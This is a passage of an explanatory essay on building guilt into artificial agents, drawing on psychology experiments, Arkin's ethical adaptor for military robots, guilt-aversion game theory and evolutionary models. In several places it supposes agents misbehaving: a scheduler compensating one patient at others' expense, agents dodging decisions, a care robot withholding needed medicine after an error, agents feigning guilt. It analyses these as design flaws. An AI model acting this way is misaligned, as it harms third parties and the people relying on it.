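| Responsibility for the harm | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by the purpose of each emotion. They argue that guilt corrects a failure to value other people enough, so it should depend mainly on how badly the victim was hurt. They argue that shame protects a person's reputation, so it should depend mainly on how clearly the person was at fault.

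Guilt also influenced payments more than shame did. Its coefficient for the number of tokens given was 0.22, compared with 0.10 for shame, a statistically significant difference. Participants reported about as much shame as guilt on average, so the difference was not due to one emotion being stronger.

The experiment shows that harm and responsibility both affect guilt, because the experimenters controlled them. They did not control guilt itself, so the link between guilt and payment is only a correlation. Participants rated their feelings after the game, so some may have inferred how guilty they had felt from how much they had paid.

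### The formula that fitted best

Zhu and colleagues then compared eight formulas for predicting how many tokens a participant would give. The best one, judged by a criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, was:

U(D) = −|κ × H/W + η − D|

Here D is the number of tokens given, H is the level of harm and W is the number of wrongdoers. Kappa (κ) measures how strongly the participant's payment responds to harm, and eta (η) is a baseline the participant pays whatever the harm. U, the utility of the payment, is highest when D equals κ × H/W + η and falls if the participant pays more or less.

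Suppose κ is 1 and η is 2. If two deciders cause a shock of level 4, each should give 1 × 4/2 + 2 = 4 tokens. Giving 3 or 5 would be equally unsatisfactory. The formula predicted the exact number of tokens 31% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing among the 11 possible payments.

The formula divides harm by the number of wrongdoers. A rival approach multiplied harm by the level of responsibility, which is 5 − W. For a shock of level 4, the two give the following results, with percentages of what a sole wrongdoer would have:

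| Wrongdoers | Harm divided by wrongdoers | Harm multiplied by responsibility level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (100%) | 16 (100%) |
| 2 | 2 (50%) | 12 (75%) |
| 3 | 1.33 (33%) | 8 (50%) |
| 4 | 1 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

The approaches differ most when a second wrongdoer is involved. Division halves the first wrongdoer's burden, while multiplication reduces it by only a quarter. Psychologists call this reduction of responsibility in groups "diffusion of responsibility". The simple rule that multiplies harm by an agent's share of responsibility gives the same result as the better formula if each of W wrongdoers has a share of 1/W.

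Dividing harm in this way need not leave the victim worse off. If every wrongdoer pays, the harm-based parts of their payments total κ × H however many there are, and each also pays the baseline. With κ at 1 and η at 2, a sole wrongdoer would pay 6 tokens for a level 4 shock, while four wrongdoers would pay 3 each, 12 in all. The victim receives less when some wrongdoers pay nothing, because the formula does not increase the others' payments to cover the missing shares.

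The formula has no term for the participant's own money, as if people did not care what compensation cost them, and it would be risky to copy this omission. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the term is missing because participants could lose at most 5 yuan, while the harm was a painful shock. An engineer therefore can't use the result to choose a guilt weight, which has to balance guilt against other gains. The formula also describes compensation rather than guilt alone, since participants with a higher κ turned both guilt and shame into larger payments.

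The brain scans also supported division. As harm per wrongdoer rose, activity fell in the striatum, which helps compute value, and in the posterior insula, which earlier studies had linked to unequal outcomes. No region responded significantly to harm multiplied by responsibility.

### Guilt over a partner's bad luck

People can also feel bad about a harm they risked but did not intend. Someone might choose an unfamiliar restaurant and enjoy their meal while a friend gets a poor one. Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) studied such cases experimentally in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* and made the raw data public as the SoDec dataset.

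Forty people took part outside a brain scanner and 44 others inside one, though head movements made the scans of four people unusable. Each participant first spent about 15 minutes playing a friendly drawing game with a partner. In each round that followed, someone chose between a safe sum and a lottery with equal chances of a high and a low payout. Participants sometimes chose only for themselves and sometimes for both players. In other rounds the partner appeared to choose for both, but a simple algorithm made those choices.

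When the choice was a lottery for both players, each player had a separate draw, so a participant could win while the partner lost. Participants rated their happiness every two rounds.

Participants were less happy when their partner got the low payout, and their happiness fell further if they had made the choice themselves. Gädeke and colleagues call this extra drop the guilt effect. It appeared in both groups of participants, whether they had won or lost their own draw, and was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.56 standard deviations. Sympathy alone should not produce it, because the partner's loss is the same whoever chose.

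Participants felt worse for having chosen badly for a friend, but being responsible made no detectable difference to how they felt when the friend won. An agent that added a guilt penalty for bad outcomes and an equal bonus for good ones would not match this pattern.

Gädeke and colleagues also tried to predict happiness from one rating to the next. Their simplest formula used only the participant's own sure rewards, expected winnings and surprises (the differences between actual and expected payouts). Another formula added only those of the partner's surprises that resulted from the participant's choices. This second formula was clearly better for the people in the scanner. For the people outside it, the two formulas scored almost the same on one standard criterion, at −1000 and −999, where lower is better.

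Every formula also included a forgetting factor, which reduced the influence of earlier rounds. Its median value was between 0.39 and 0.46, so an event two rounds back had only about 15 to 21% of its original influence. The effect on participants' mood soon faded even though they had no way to compensate their partner. This is a reason not to rely on mood alone to keep track of a debt to a victim.

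### Guilt in the brain, and the problem of naming it

In the scanner, the left anterior insula responded more to a partner's low payout when the participant had made the choice. Earlier studies had linked this region to guilt. However, the effect was weak and the cluster was small, at 22 voxels (the tiny cubes that make up a brain image). The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.024) when the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within the left anterior insula.

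The overall pattern of activity also resembled a "guilt signature" that other researchers had derived from two earlier experiments. But participants whose activity matched the signature more closely did not show a larger drop in happiness. The anterior insula also responds to other people's pain, to disgust and to emotions generally, so its activity doesn't prove that a particular person feels guilty. The result also gives engineers no reason to build a separate guilt module.

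Gädeke and colleagues inferred guilt from participants' happiness ratings, without asking whether they felt guilty. They acknowledge that some participants may instead have felt shame, regret or a sense of failure. They defend the choice by pointing out that naming an emotion can change it and that people may give the answer that makes them look good. Zhu and colleagues asked about guilt, but only after the game, because asking during it could have influenced the payments. The ratings therefore depend on memory and on what each participant understood by "guilt" and "shame".

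In both studies, people responded to another person's loss and to their own part in causing it. This agreement is more convincing because the studies have different weaknesses. But both used small stakes and misled participants about the other players, and neither followed anyone who had seriously wronged a friend. They provide little evidence about how long guilt over such a wrong lasts or how much people would sacrifice to be rid of it.

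### When guilt does damage

In most guilt experiments, the only money a guilty person can give the victim is their own. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2011) added a third person and found that guilty people gave more to their victim, but at the third person's expense instead of their own.

Suppose a man divides 10 units between himself, a friend he has wronged and a bystander. Without guilt, he might keep 4 and give the others 3 each. If guilt affected him as de Hooge and colleagues found, he might still keep 4 but give his friend 5 and the bystander 1. The friend would see this as generous, although the extra 2 units would come entirely from the bystander's share.

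A machine could easily make amends to one person at other people's expense. A hospital scheduling program that had wrongly delayed one patient might move her ahead of patients who had been waiting longer. If the program's guilt depended only on her delay, it would fall while the total delay stayed the same. Giving guilt more weight would make the program push other patients back even further.

Guilt can also be misplaced. In Zhu and colleagues' game, every picture contained exactly 20 dots, so neither "more than 20" nor "fewer than 20" was ever correct. The experimenters had decided in advance who would appear to be wrong. Participants still felt guilty and paid compensation. This was reasonable given what they believed, but it means people can be made to pay for harm they did not do. A machine that relied on a shared record of who had caused what would have the same weakness, since anyone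 able to falsify the record could collect compensation.

A participant in the lottery experiment could choose the better bet and still feel worse after the partner lost. An agent penalised for such bad luck might learn to avoid every risk on other people's behalf, even those worth taking. The human participants showed little sign of this. By one measure, they were slightly more cautious when choosing for a partner as well as themselves, but only in the group outside the scanner. A more robust measure showed no difference in either group.

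People may avoid making choices. Gädeke and colleagues found that participants were less happy after making a choice themselves, whatever the outcome. They also discuss an earlier experiment in which people could pass a risky decision to their group, and most were reluctant to take responsibility for others. Guilt did not explain that reluctance, but an artificial agent that loses utility through guilt would also have an incentive to avoid choosing, because it could keep its guilt at zero by handing every difficult decision to someone else.

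Researchers seem to disagree about whether a strong tendency to feel guilt is harmful. Gädeke and colleagues link unusually high sensitivity to guilt with depression and anxiety, and unusually low sensitivity with psychopathy. In the research that Zhu and colleagues summarise, guilt is usually harmless or even goes with better mental health. This may be partly because questionnaires mostly ask about clear misdeeds, for which guilt is appropriate and repair is possible. Repair can't relieve guilt that is out of proportion to the harm or that concerns something the person could not have prevented.

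Under the compensation formula, an agent's guilt could be excessive in two ways. If κ is too high, the agent overcompensates for serious harm, and if η is too high, it overcompensates for trivial harm, because the baseline does not depend on what happened. An engineer who knew only that an agent was overcompensating would need to compare its compensation for small and large harms before changing either number.

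### What a faithful model would need

A machine's counterpart to human guilt should grow with the harm and with the agent's responsibility for it. It should concern a particular victim, push the agent towards repair and ease once the agent has done so. The evidence is best for harm and responsibility, which Zhu and colleagues varied directly. It is weakest for relief, because they cite earlier research in which altruistic behaviour relieved guilt but did not measure participants' guilt before and after they paid.

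A program could meet these requirements by keeping a separate entry for each victim. Suppose agents A and C together carelessly cause B to lose 8 units, and are equally responsible. A's entry for B is then 4. If A gives B 3 units, the entry falls to 1. If A gives the 3 units to a charity instead, the entry stays at 4 because B is no better off.

Such entries can also deal with repayment that takes from a third party. If A takes 3 units from D and gives them to B, A's entry for B falls to 1, but A has now harmed D and must open an entry of 3 for D. A's total is still 4, so taking from D has gained it nothing. This works only if A counts harm it does while making amends like any other harm, which the people in de Hooge's experiments apparently did not do.

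## Building guilt into a single agent's choices

Guilt can affect an agent's decisions at two times. After a harmful act, it can restrict what the agent does next. Before an act, the agent can predict how much guilt each option would bring and count that guilt against the option.

In the earlier example, agent A holds 10 units and has told agent B to expect 8. If guilt affects A only after it acts, nothing stops A from keeping all 10 the first time. Guilt then removes that option in later rounds, which helps later partners but not B. If A anticipates guilt, it may give B the 8 units straight away.

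### The ethical adaptor: guilt that removes options

The guilt component that Ronald Arkin's group designed for military robots operates after a robot has acted. Arkin and Patrick Ulam introduced it in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Arkin, Ulam and Wagner tested it in a simulator and describe it more fully in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*.

A separate component, the ethical governor, checks each proposed attack before the robot fires. It applies prohibitions from the laws of war and estimates how much unintended damage the attack would do. In one simulated mission, the governor stops a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as protected cultural property. The adaptor starts operating only after the robot has fired.

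The robot then estimates the actual damage from its sensors, reports from ground commanders and other intelligence. It looks at noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings, and compares each with the governor's prediction. Guilt rises whenever:

actual damage − predicted damage > tolerance

If the tolerance for noncombatant casualties is 0, one unexpected casualty is enough. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise guilt.

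To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck (2003). The original model predicts how likely a particular person is to feel guilty in a particular situation:

logit(P) = a × (β − θ)

P is the probability of guilt, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). β is the situation's power to induce guilt, θ is the person's guilt threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. When β equals θ, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. When β exceeds θ by 1 and a is 1, the chance is 73%.

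Beta is a weighted sum of several components plus a constant. In people, the components include seeing oneself as responsible, seeing that one has broken a norm, worrying about the act and wanting to make restitution.

Arkin and colleagues drop the logit, so the right-hand side gives an amount of guilt instead of a probability. They also replace the human components with four measures of damage:

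| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military importance allows | 25 |

The factor a now depends on the mission's importance. It is 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Arkin and colleagues chose all these values arbitrarily and warn against using them in real missions.

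In the simulated run, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance, and the maximum guilt is 100. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects that it badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculates:

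guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The calculation treats the two unexpected deaths as a single step of underestimation. If it had counted 50 for each death, guilt would have been 95.25.

The adaptor disables weapons as guilt rises. It groups them by destructive power and gives the most destructive group the lowest guilt threshold. With guilt at 57.75, the helicopter loses its bombs for the rest of the mission. It attacks its next target with missiles and again causes more casualties than it predicted, and its guilt reaches the maximum. All its weapons then shut down, although it can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during the mission, and the weapons stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the helicopter's performance afterwards.

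The run shows that the mechanism works as designed. Testing whether it reduces harm would require running the same missions with and without it.

Of the 57.75 points of guilt, 56.25 come from the robot's wrong predictions and only 1.5 from the deaths themselves. Twenty deaths that the robot had predicted and its rules allowed would add at most 15 points. On a mission of high importance, the same bombing, with the same deaths, would have produced only 38.5 points. Human guilt, by contrast, depends mainly on the harm and on one's responsibility for it.

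The adaptor also has no way to repair harm. It keeps one running total but no record of whom the robot hurt, so the robot cannot compensate its victims, and helping them would not lower the total. Arkin and colleagues mention another psychological model, by Amodio and colleagues, in which guilt makes people withdraw from the person they offended and then approach once they have a chance to make amends, but the adaptor reproduces only the withdrawal.

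The adaptor also doesn't correct the cause of the error. The helicopter's second prediction was wrong too, and weaker weapons only limit the damage a bad prediction can do. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not yet built it.

Finally, the robot has no motive to avoid guilt. While it still has its bombs, it decides whether to use them without considering the guilt a strike might cause.

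### Simple guilt: counting the cost beforehand

For guilt to influence a choice in advance, it has to appear in the agent's utility. The economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, provide a formula for this, which they call simple guilt:

utility = own payoff − guilt weight × shortfall

The shortfall is how much less another person gets from the agent's choice than that person expected. Simple guilt compares the other person's payoff with what that person expected, so the agent needs a belief about the other person's belief. The adaptor instead compares damage with the robot's own prediction.

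If B expects 8 and A keeps everything, the shortfall is 8, so A's utility is 10 − 8 × its guilt weight. If A gives up 4 units, B receives the expected 8, and A's utility is 6. A keeps everything only if its guilt weight is below 0.5.

If B expects only 2, keeping everything leaves a shortfall of 2. A's utility from keeping everything is then 10 − 2 × the guilt weight, and A keeps everything unless that weight is above 2. The same agent can be generous to someone who expects a lot and selfish to someone who expects little.

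| B's expectation | A's utility from keeping (w = guilt weight) | A keeps if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 2w | 2 |
| 4 | 10 − 4w | 1 |
| 8 | 10 − 8w | 0.5 |
| 12 | 10 − 8w | 0.5 |

In the last row, B expects 12 but A can provide at most 8, so A lets B down by 4 even when it gives. Battigalli and Dufwenberg subtract this unavoidable part, so A's guilt for keeping is 12 − 4 = 8. Under their formula, A gains nothing by exceeding B's expectations, such as when B expects 2 and receives 8.

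An agent with simple guilt can end up richer because of it. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's games, Ann can stop, leaving her and Bob with, say, 2 each, or continue and give Bob a turn. Bob can then stop, leaving Ann with 0 and himself with 1, or let Ann choose between sharing, for 3 each, and grabbing 6 for herself. Without guilt, Ann would grab the 6. Bob would therefore stop if he got a turn, so Ann stops first and gets 2. But if Bob expects 2 at the outset and Ann's guilt weight is above 1.5, guilt makes grabbing worth less than 3 to her. Bob can then safely let her choose, and both get 3. This relies on Bob knowing that Ann is prone to guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume that players know each other's guilt weights, which they admit is far-fetched.

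### How expectations can mislead an agent

B can exploit simple guilt by overstating its expectations. Suppose A's guilt weight is 1 and B really expects 2. Keeping everything would give A a utility of 8, compared with 6 for giving, so A would keep everything. If B claims to expect 8 and A believes it, keeping everything gives A a utility of only 2, so A gives. As a result of the false claim, A ends up with 4 fewer units and B with 8 more.

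Subtracting the unavoidable shortfall means B gains nothing by claiming to expect 12 instead of 8, which limits this trick but doesn't prevent it. A could count only expectations that it created itself, for example through a promise. It could also use their past dealings, rather than B's claims, to estimate what B has reason to expect.

Low expectations cause the opposite problem. A customer used to bad service may expect nothing, and an agent with simple guilt can then treat her badly without feeling guilty. If A has a guilt weight of 1 but always keeps everything and gives B nothing, B learns to expect 0, so A's guilt for keeping everything also falls to 0.

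Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove a general result of this kind for games without chance in which everyone chooses at the same time. An outcome is an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Any equilibrium for selfish players remains an equilibrium when they have simple guilt, because each player receives exactly what they expected and so nobody is let down. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a guilt weight above two-thirds makes mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains stable however high the weight.

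Simple guilt can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose Ann chooses between a safe option that gives Bob 5 and a gamble that gives him 12 or 0 with equal chances. The gamble is better for Bob on average, at 6. But if Bob expects Ann to gamble, he expects 6, and the gamble lets him down by 3 on average because half the time he gets nothing. The safe option lets him down by only 1. If Ann's own payoff is the same either way, any positive guilt weight makes her choose the safe option, even though it is worse for Bob on average. A financial adviser program built on simple guilt could have the same bias.

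Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define "guilt from blame", which depends on how far the other person thinks the agent intended to let them down. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2, and Cleo sees only that the money is gone. Suppose both have a guilt weight of 1.5 and Cleo expects neither to steal. With simple guilt, stealing alone gives Ann 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1, so she refrains. With guilt from blame, Ann bears only half the blame if Cleo thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to be the thief. Stealing then gives Ann 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she steals. Simple guilt is therefore the better choice for a machine that is meant to behave well when nobody can trace its actions.

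### Do people act on what others expect?

Economists call the motive behind simple guilt "guilt aversion". They often test it with trust games, in which one person (the truster) takes a risk that pays off only if another (the trustee) behaves well.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, gave trusters a choice between staying out, which paid both players $5, and going in. If the truster went in, the trustee could either take $14 and leave the truster with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the truster $12 unless it showed a 1. Rolling cost the trustee $4 and gave the truster $10 on average. Nobody told trusters what the trustee had chosen, so a truster who got nothing could not tell whether the trustee had been selfish or had rolled a 1.

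If a trustee thinks the truster puts the chance of a roll at τ (tau), not rolling lets the truster down by 10τ dollars. A guilt-averse trustee rolls when 14 − guilt weight × 10τ is less than 10. With a guilt weight of 0.6, for example, the trustee rolls if τ is above two-thirds.

After making their choices, trustees guessed what chance of a roll the trusters who went in had expected, and earned $5 if their guess was accurate. As guilt aversion predicts, trustees who rolled made higher guesses than those who did not. The difference was between 15 and 30 percentage points in all five versions of the experiment.

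Messages also made trustees more likely to roll, but only when the trustees sent them. In the basic version, 44% of trustees rolled without messages, compared with 67% when they could first send the truster a note. When staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5, the figures were 25% and 49%. Notes from trusters had no detectable effect, with 39% of trustees rolling. People who would benefit from others' generosity seem unable to talk them into it easily, although the experiment did not test the effect of deliberately inflating expectations.

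Promises had the clearest association with behaviour. Across the two versions with notes from trustees, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of the rest. People who already planned to roll may have been more willing to promise, so promising may not have caused the whole difference. The trustees' guesses about expectations differed much less between the two groups, at 63% and 55%, so it is doubtful that expectations explain the whole effect of a promise.

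Charness and Dufwenberg argue against the idea that people keep promises because they dislike lying, whatever the other person expects. Among trustees with similar guesses, those who could send notes were no more likely to roll than those who received them. Trustees with higher guesses were also more likely to roll when nobody could send a note and so nobody could lie.

Later trust-game experiments, including one by Chang and colleagues (2011), also supported guilt aversion. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* reports a similar pattern in a game where one player invests money and a second player decides how much to return. The second players returned 36% of the total on average and thought investors expected 44%. The more they thought an investor expected, the more they returned. They also said they would have felt guiltier if they had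 returned less, which is more direct evidence of anticipated guilt than their choices alone.

### The challenge from Ellingsen and colleagues

Charness and Dufwenberg themselves discuss another possible explanation for these correlations, the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. A trustee who plans to roll may suppose that most trustees would roll, and therefore that trusters expect it. The plan would then cause the belief rather than result from it.

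To rule this out, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, asked recipients what they expected and showed each answer to the person who would decide their payment. The experimenters did not let recipients know that anyone would see their answers, because recipients who believed the deciders were guilt-averse would have had a reason to exaggerate.

They ran three experiments with students in Sweden and Norway. The first was a dictator game, in which one person decided how to divide money with another. The second was a trust game in which the trustee received five times the truster's stake and could return part of it, and the third closely copied Charness and Dufwenberg's game. A correlation of 1 between generosity and the recipient's expectation would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

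| Game | Pairs analysed | Correlation between expectation and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game with returns | 88 | 0.085 |
| Trust game with a die | 44 | −0.071 |

None of the correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the die game, trustees who rolled had seen an average expectation of 42%, while those who did not roll had seen 46%. This difference was small and in the opposite direction to the one guilt aversion would produce. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion was unimportant in their experiments and that false consensus may have produced the earlier results.

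The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than correlations with people's own guesses. But they do not rule out a modest effect, because the second experiment's result is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.3.

An average near zero can also hide people who react in opposite ways. Khalmetski and colleagues (2015) found that some people in dictator games want to exceed expectations. They may give less when the recipient expects a lot, because exceeding that expectation would cost too much, while a guilt-averse person gives more. Khalmetski (2016), Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) and Danilov and colleagues (2021) reported that giving rose with expectations only up to a point and then fell. People seem to pay more attention to expectations they consider reasonable. A machine could copy this by ignoring expectations above a fair share, which would also limit what others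 could gain by exaggerating what they expect.

Other researchers have also told trustees what trusters believe. *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* and *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences* both use this method to compare men and women. In an example from the second paper, a truster thinks there is an 80% chance that the trustee will cooperate. Cooperating gives the truster 780 yen and the trustee 650, while defecting gives the truster 220 and the trustee 910.

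The truster therefore expects 0.8 × 780 + 0.2 × 220 = 668 yen, and defection leaves them 448 yen short of that. The trustee gains 260 yen by defecting, so simple guilt predicts cooperation if the trustee's guilt weight is above 260/448, or 0.58. If the truster put the chance of cooperation at 20%, the cut-off would be 2.32. A person's choices across many payoffs and beliefs can therefore help to show how much weight they give to guilt.

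A later meta-analysis supports the broader claim that guilt is linked to prosocial behaviour. In *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of people prone to guilt and of people whom researchers had made to feel guilty. They concluded that the link holds for both kinds of guilt and that selective publication does not explain it. But such guilt can come from many sources besides disappointing someone, so the meta-analysis does not show whether people respond to others' expectations as such. Simple guilt may still be a useful rule for a machine, but its designer can't claim that psychologists and economists have shown that people decide this way.

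### Guilt as distance from an ideal

Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, make guilt independent of what anyone expects. Each outcome has a degree of ideality, which measures how well it fits the agent's moral values. Guilt is the gap between the actual outcome and the most ideal one that the agent could have reached, given what everyone else did:

guilt = ideality of the best available outcome − ideality of the actual outcome

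The agent multiplies this gap by its guilt weight and subtracts the result from its payoff.

Gaudou and colleagues try two ideals. One, from the economist John Harsanyi, measures an outcome by the sum of everyone's utilities. The other, from the philosopher John Rawls, measures it by the utility of whoever is worst off. If each unit in the running example counts as one unit of utility, keeping everything produces a total of 10 and leaves the worse-off agent with 0. Giving produces a total of 14 and leaves the worse-off agent, now A, with 6.

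| What guilt measures | Guilt if A keeps everything | A keeps if its guilt weight is below |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall when B expects 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Shortfall when B expects 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from Harsanyi's ideal | 14 − 10 = 4 | 1 |
| Distance from Rawls's ideal | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0.67 |

B cannot change the last two rows by claiming to expect more. It might still change them by exaggerating how much it needs the units, because both ideals depend on how much each agent benefits. Promises do not affect the ideals either, so A would register the same guilt for keeping everything even if it had never told B to expect anything.

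In the general version of Harsanyi's ideal, an agent can give less weight to some people's utilities than to others'. If A counts B's utility at half its value, giving has an ideality of 6 + 4 = 10, the same as keeping, so A registers no guilt for keeping everything. If A counts it at a quarter, A registers guilt for giving. A designer who introduces such partiality needs to check that it does not reverse the agent's values.

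The ideals also lead to different behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. Gaudou and colleagues used payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Whatever the partner does, defecting gains the agent 1 and reduces the total payoff by 1. With Harsanyi's ideal, an agent with a guilt weight above 1 therefore always cooperates, even with a partner that always defects.

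With Rawls's ideal, the agent has a reason to cooperate only if its partner may cooperate too. Defecting on a cooperator reduces the lowest payoff from 2 to 0, which produces guilt of 2. But cooperating with a defector also produces guilt, because it leaves the agent with 0 when both could have had 1. At a guilt weight of 1, the agent cooperates if it puts the chance of its partner cooperating above two-thirds. At a weight of 2, the threshold falls to one-half. However high the weight, the agent never cooperates when that chance is one-third or less.

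Gaudou and colleagues simulated about a hundred agents with guilt weights from 0 to 10, repeatedly pairing them at random over 5,000 steps. Each agent predicted a partner's next move from how often that partner had cooperated with it before. Agents with high guilt weights did worse under Harsanyi's ideal, because guiltless partners exploited them, but under Rawls's ideal they earned more on average than agents with no guilt.

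Gaudou and colleagues' simulation shows that the choice of ideal can determine whether guilt leaves an agent open to exploitation. It does not support their further conclusion that Rawls's values are the ones that emerge from an evolutionary point of view, because the agents never reproduced, changed their guilt weights or switched ideals.

### Matching the design to the task

Removing an agent's options after it causes harm suits machines that can do serious damage and whose predictions may be wrong. It requires no knowledge of what victims expected, and the agent can't offset its guilt against the benefits of another risky act. But it assumes that doing less is safer, which is often true of weapons but not of care. Arkin hoped to extend moral emotions to robots that look after children or elderly people. If such a robot gave a patient the wrong medicine and then refused to give any more,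 the patient could miss doses she needs. The robot would have to hand over to a nurse before it withdrew.

Simple guilt suits work in which people plan around what an agent tells them, such as deliveries or appointments. A courier program could cancel a promised visit for a more profitable job only if the extra profit outweighed the guilt of letting the customer down. The program should use its own confirmation message to determine what the customer expected, since she can exaggerate her expectations but can't easily alter the program's copy of the message.

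An ideal works better than expectations for dividing something scarce among people whose expectations differ for unfair reasons. If a program allocates hospital beds, a confident patient should not get one sooner than a timid patient who is just as ill. Rawls's ideal would favour whoever is worst off, while Harsanyi's would favour whoever benefits most, so the hospital has to choose between them before anyone sets a guilt weight.

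Some machines need guilt both before and after they act, because an agent that anticipates guilt can still cause harm. If A gives up 4 units but sends them to the wrong address, weighing its guilt beforehand has not helped B. A still has to make up the missing 8 units, and it should check the address before sending anything else.

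## Keeping guilty agents from being exploited by guiltless ones

An agent that registers guilt after every defection is easy to exploit, as agents with Harsanyi's ideal were in Gaudou and colleagues' simulation. This does not settle whether such guilt would survive in a population where agents abandon strategies that earn little.

Evolutionary game theory addresses this. Each agent in a population has a fixed strategy, plays against others and collects payoffs, and strategies that earn more get copied more. In a common version, agent A compares itself with a randomly chosen agent B and copies B's strategy with this probability:

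chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

The number β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If β is 1 and B earns 1 more than A, A copies B 73% of the time. If B earns 1 less, A still copies B 27% of the time. Agents in such a model don't reason about what to do. Occasionally one switches to a random strategy, so a strategy that has died out can return.

### A counter, a threshold and a cost

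*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) builds guilt into the agents' strategies. Each agent has a guilt threshold and a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong, which here means defecting. When the counter reaches the threshold, an emotional agent takes a guilt penalty, γ (gamma), which lowers the counter by 1. It may then switch from defecting to cooperating to avoid another penalty.

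The payoff a guilty agent gives up represents an apology or, where no apology is possible, self-punishment. The partner receives none of it. The threshold is similar to the one in Arkin's ethical adaptor, but the agent loses payoff instead of weapons.

The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. With c = 1 and b = 2, two cooperators earn 1 each per round and two defectors earn 0. If only one agent defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1.

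Pereira and colleagues compared two versions of guilt. In one, an agent registers guilt after every defection, whatever its partner does. Guiltless defectors took over the population at every guilt cost. In the other version, an agent registers guilt only if its partner cooperated or showed guilt about its own defection. Agents that reform can then hold their own against defectors if:

c < γ < (number of rounds − 1) × (b − c)

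If guilt lowers an agent's payoff by less than cooperating does, the agent does better by defecting in every round and taking the loss from guilt each time, which Pereira and colleagues compare to pretending to feel guilty. If guilt lowers the payoff by more than the later rounds of cooperation raise it, the agent would have done better without guilt. To avoid both problems over ten rounds with c = 1 and b = 2, the loss from guilt, γ, must be between 1 and 9.

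That condition compares strategies only two at a time. When all the strategies competed, reforming agents were the most common type only for guilt costs from about 1 to 1.5. With b = 4, the range widened to about 1 to 5.

### Six strategies

Theodor Cimpeanu, Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han put both kinds of guilt into the same population in their 2025 journal article *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. Agents with non-social guilt need to know only what they have done. Agents with social guilt must also find out whether their partner is guilty, so they pay an extra social cost, γs.

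| Strategy | Behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator (C) | always cooperates | none |
| Unconditional defector (D) | always defects | none |
| Non-social guilt without reform (DGDN) | always defects | γ every round |
| Non-social guilt with reform (DGCN) | defects once, then cooperates | γ once |
| Social guilt without reform (DGDS) | always defects | γs every round, plus γ if the partner cooperates or shows guilt |
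| Social guilt with reform (DGCS) | defects once, then cooperates if the partner cooperated or showed guilt | γ and γs once, or γs every round against a guiltless defector |

In the codes, the first letter is the opening move, G stands for guilt, the third letter is the later move, and N or S means non-social or social.

These agents are abstract strategies, not language-model agents. They can't talk, read an apology or form an opinion of a partner, and "showing guilt" is only an assumption built into the payoffs. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* compares them to much simpler versions of the characters in the video game *The Sims*.

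### Ten rounds against a defector

Suppose an unconditional defector plays ten rounds against an agent with non-social guilt and then ten against an agent with social guilt. Both guilty agents are the type that reforms. Let c = 1, b = 2, γ = 2 and γs = 0.1. The payoffs below follow the matrix in the preprint, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023). The matrix in the journal version also applies the social cost to non-social agents, which looks like a misprint because it contradicts the conditions derived in both versions.

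| | Defector | Non-social guilt | Defector | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Each of rounds 2 to 10 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 18 | −11 | 0 | −1 |

Both players defect in the first round. The agent with non-social guilt loses 2, reforms and then cooperates nine times with a partner that never cooperates back, so the partner gains 18. The agent with social guilt finds that its partner is not guilty, so it registers no guilt itself and keeps defecting. The partner then gains nothing, and the agent's only loss comes from checking.

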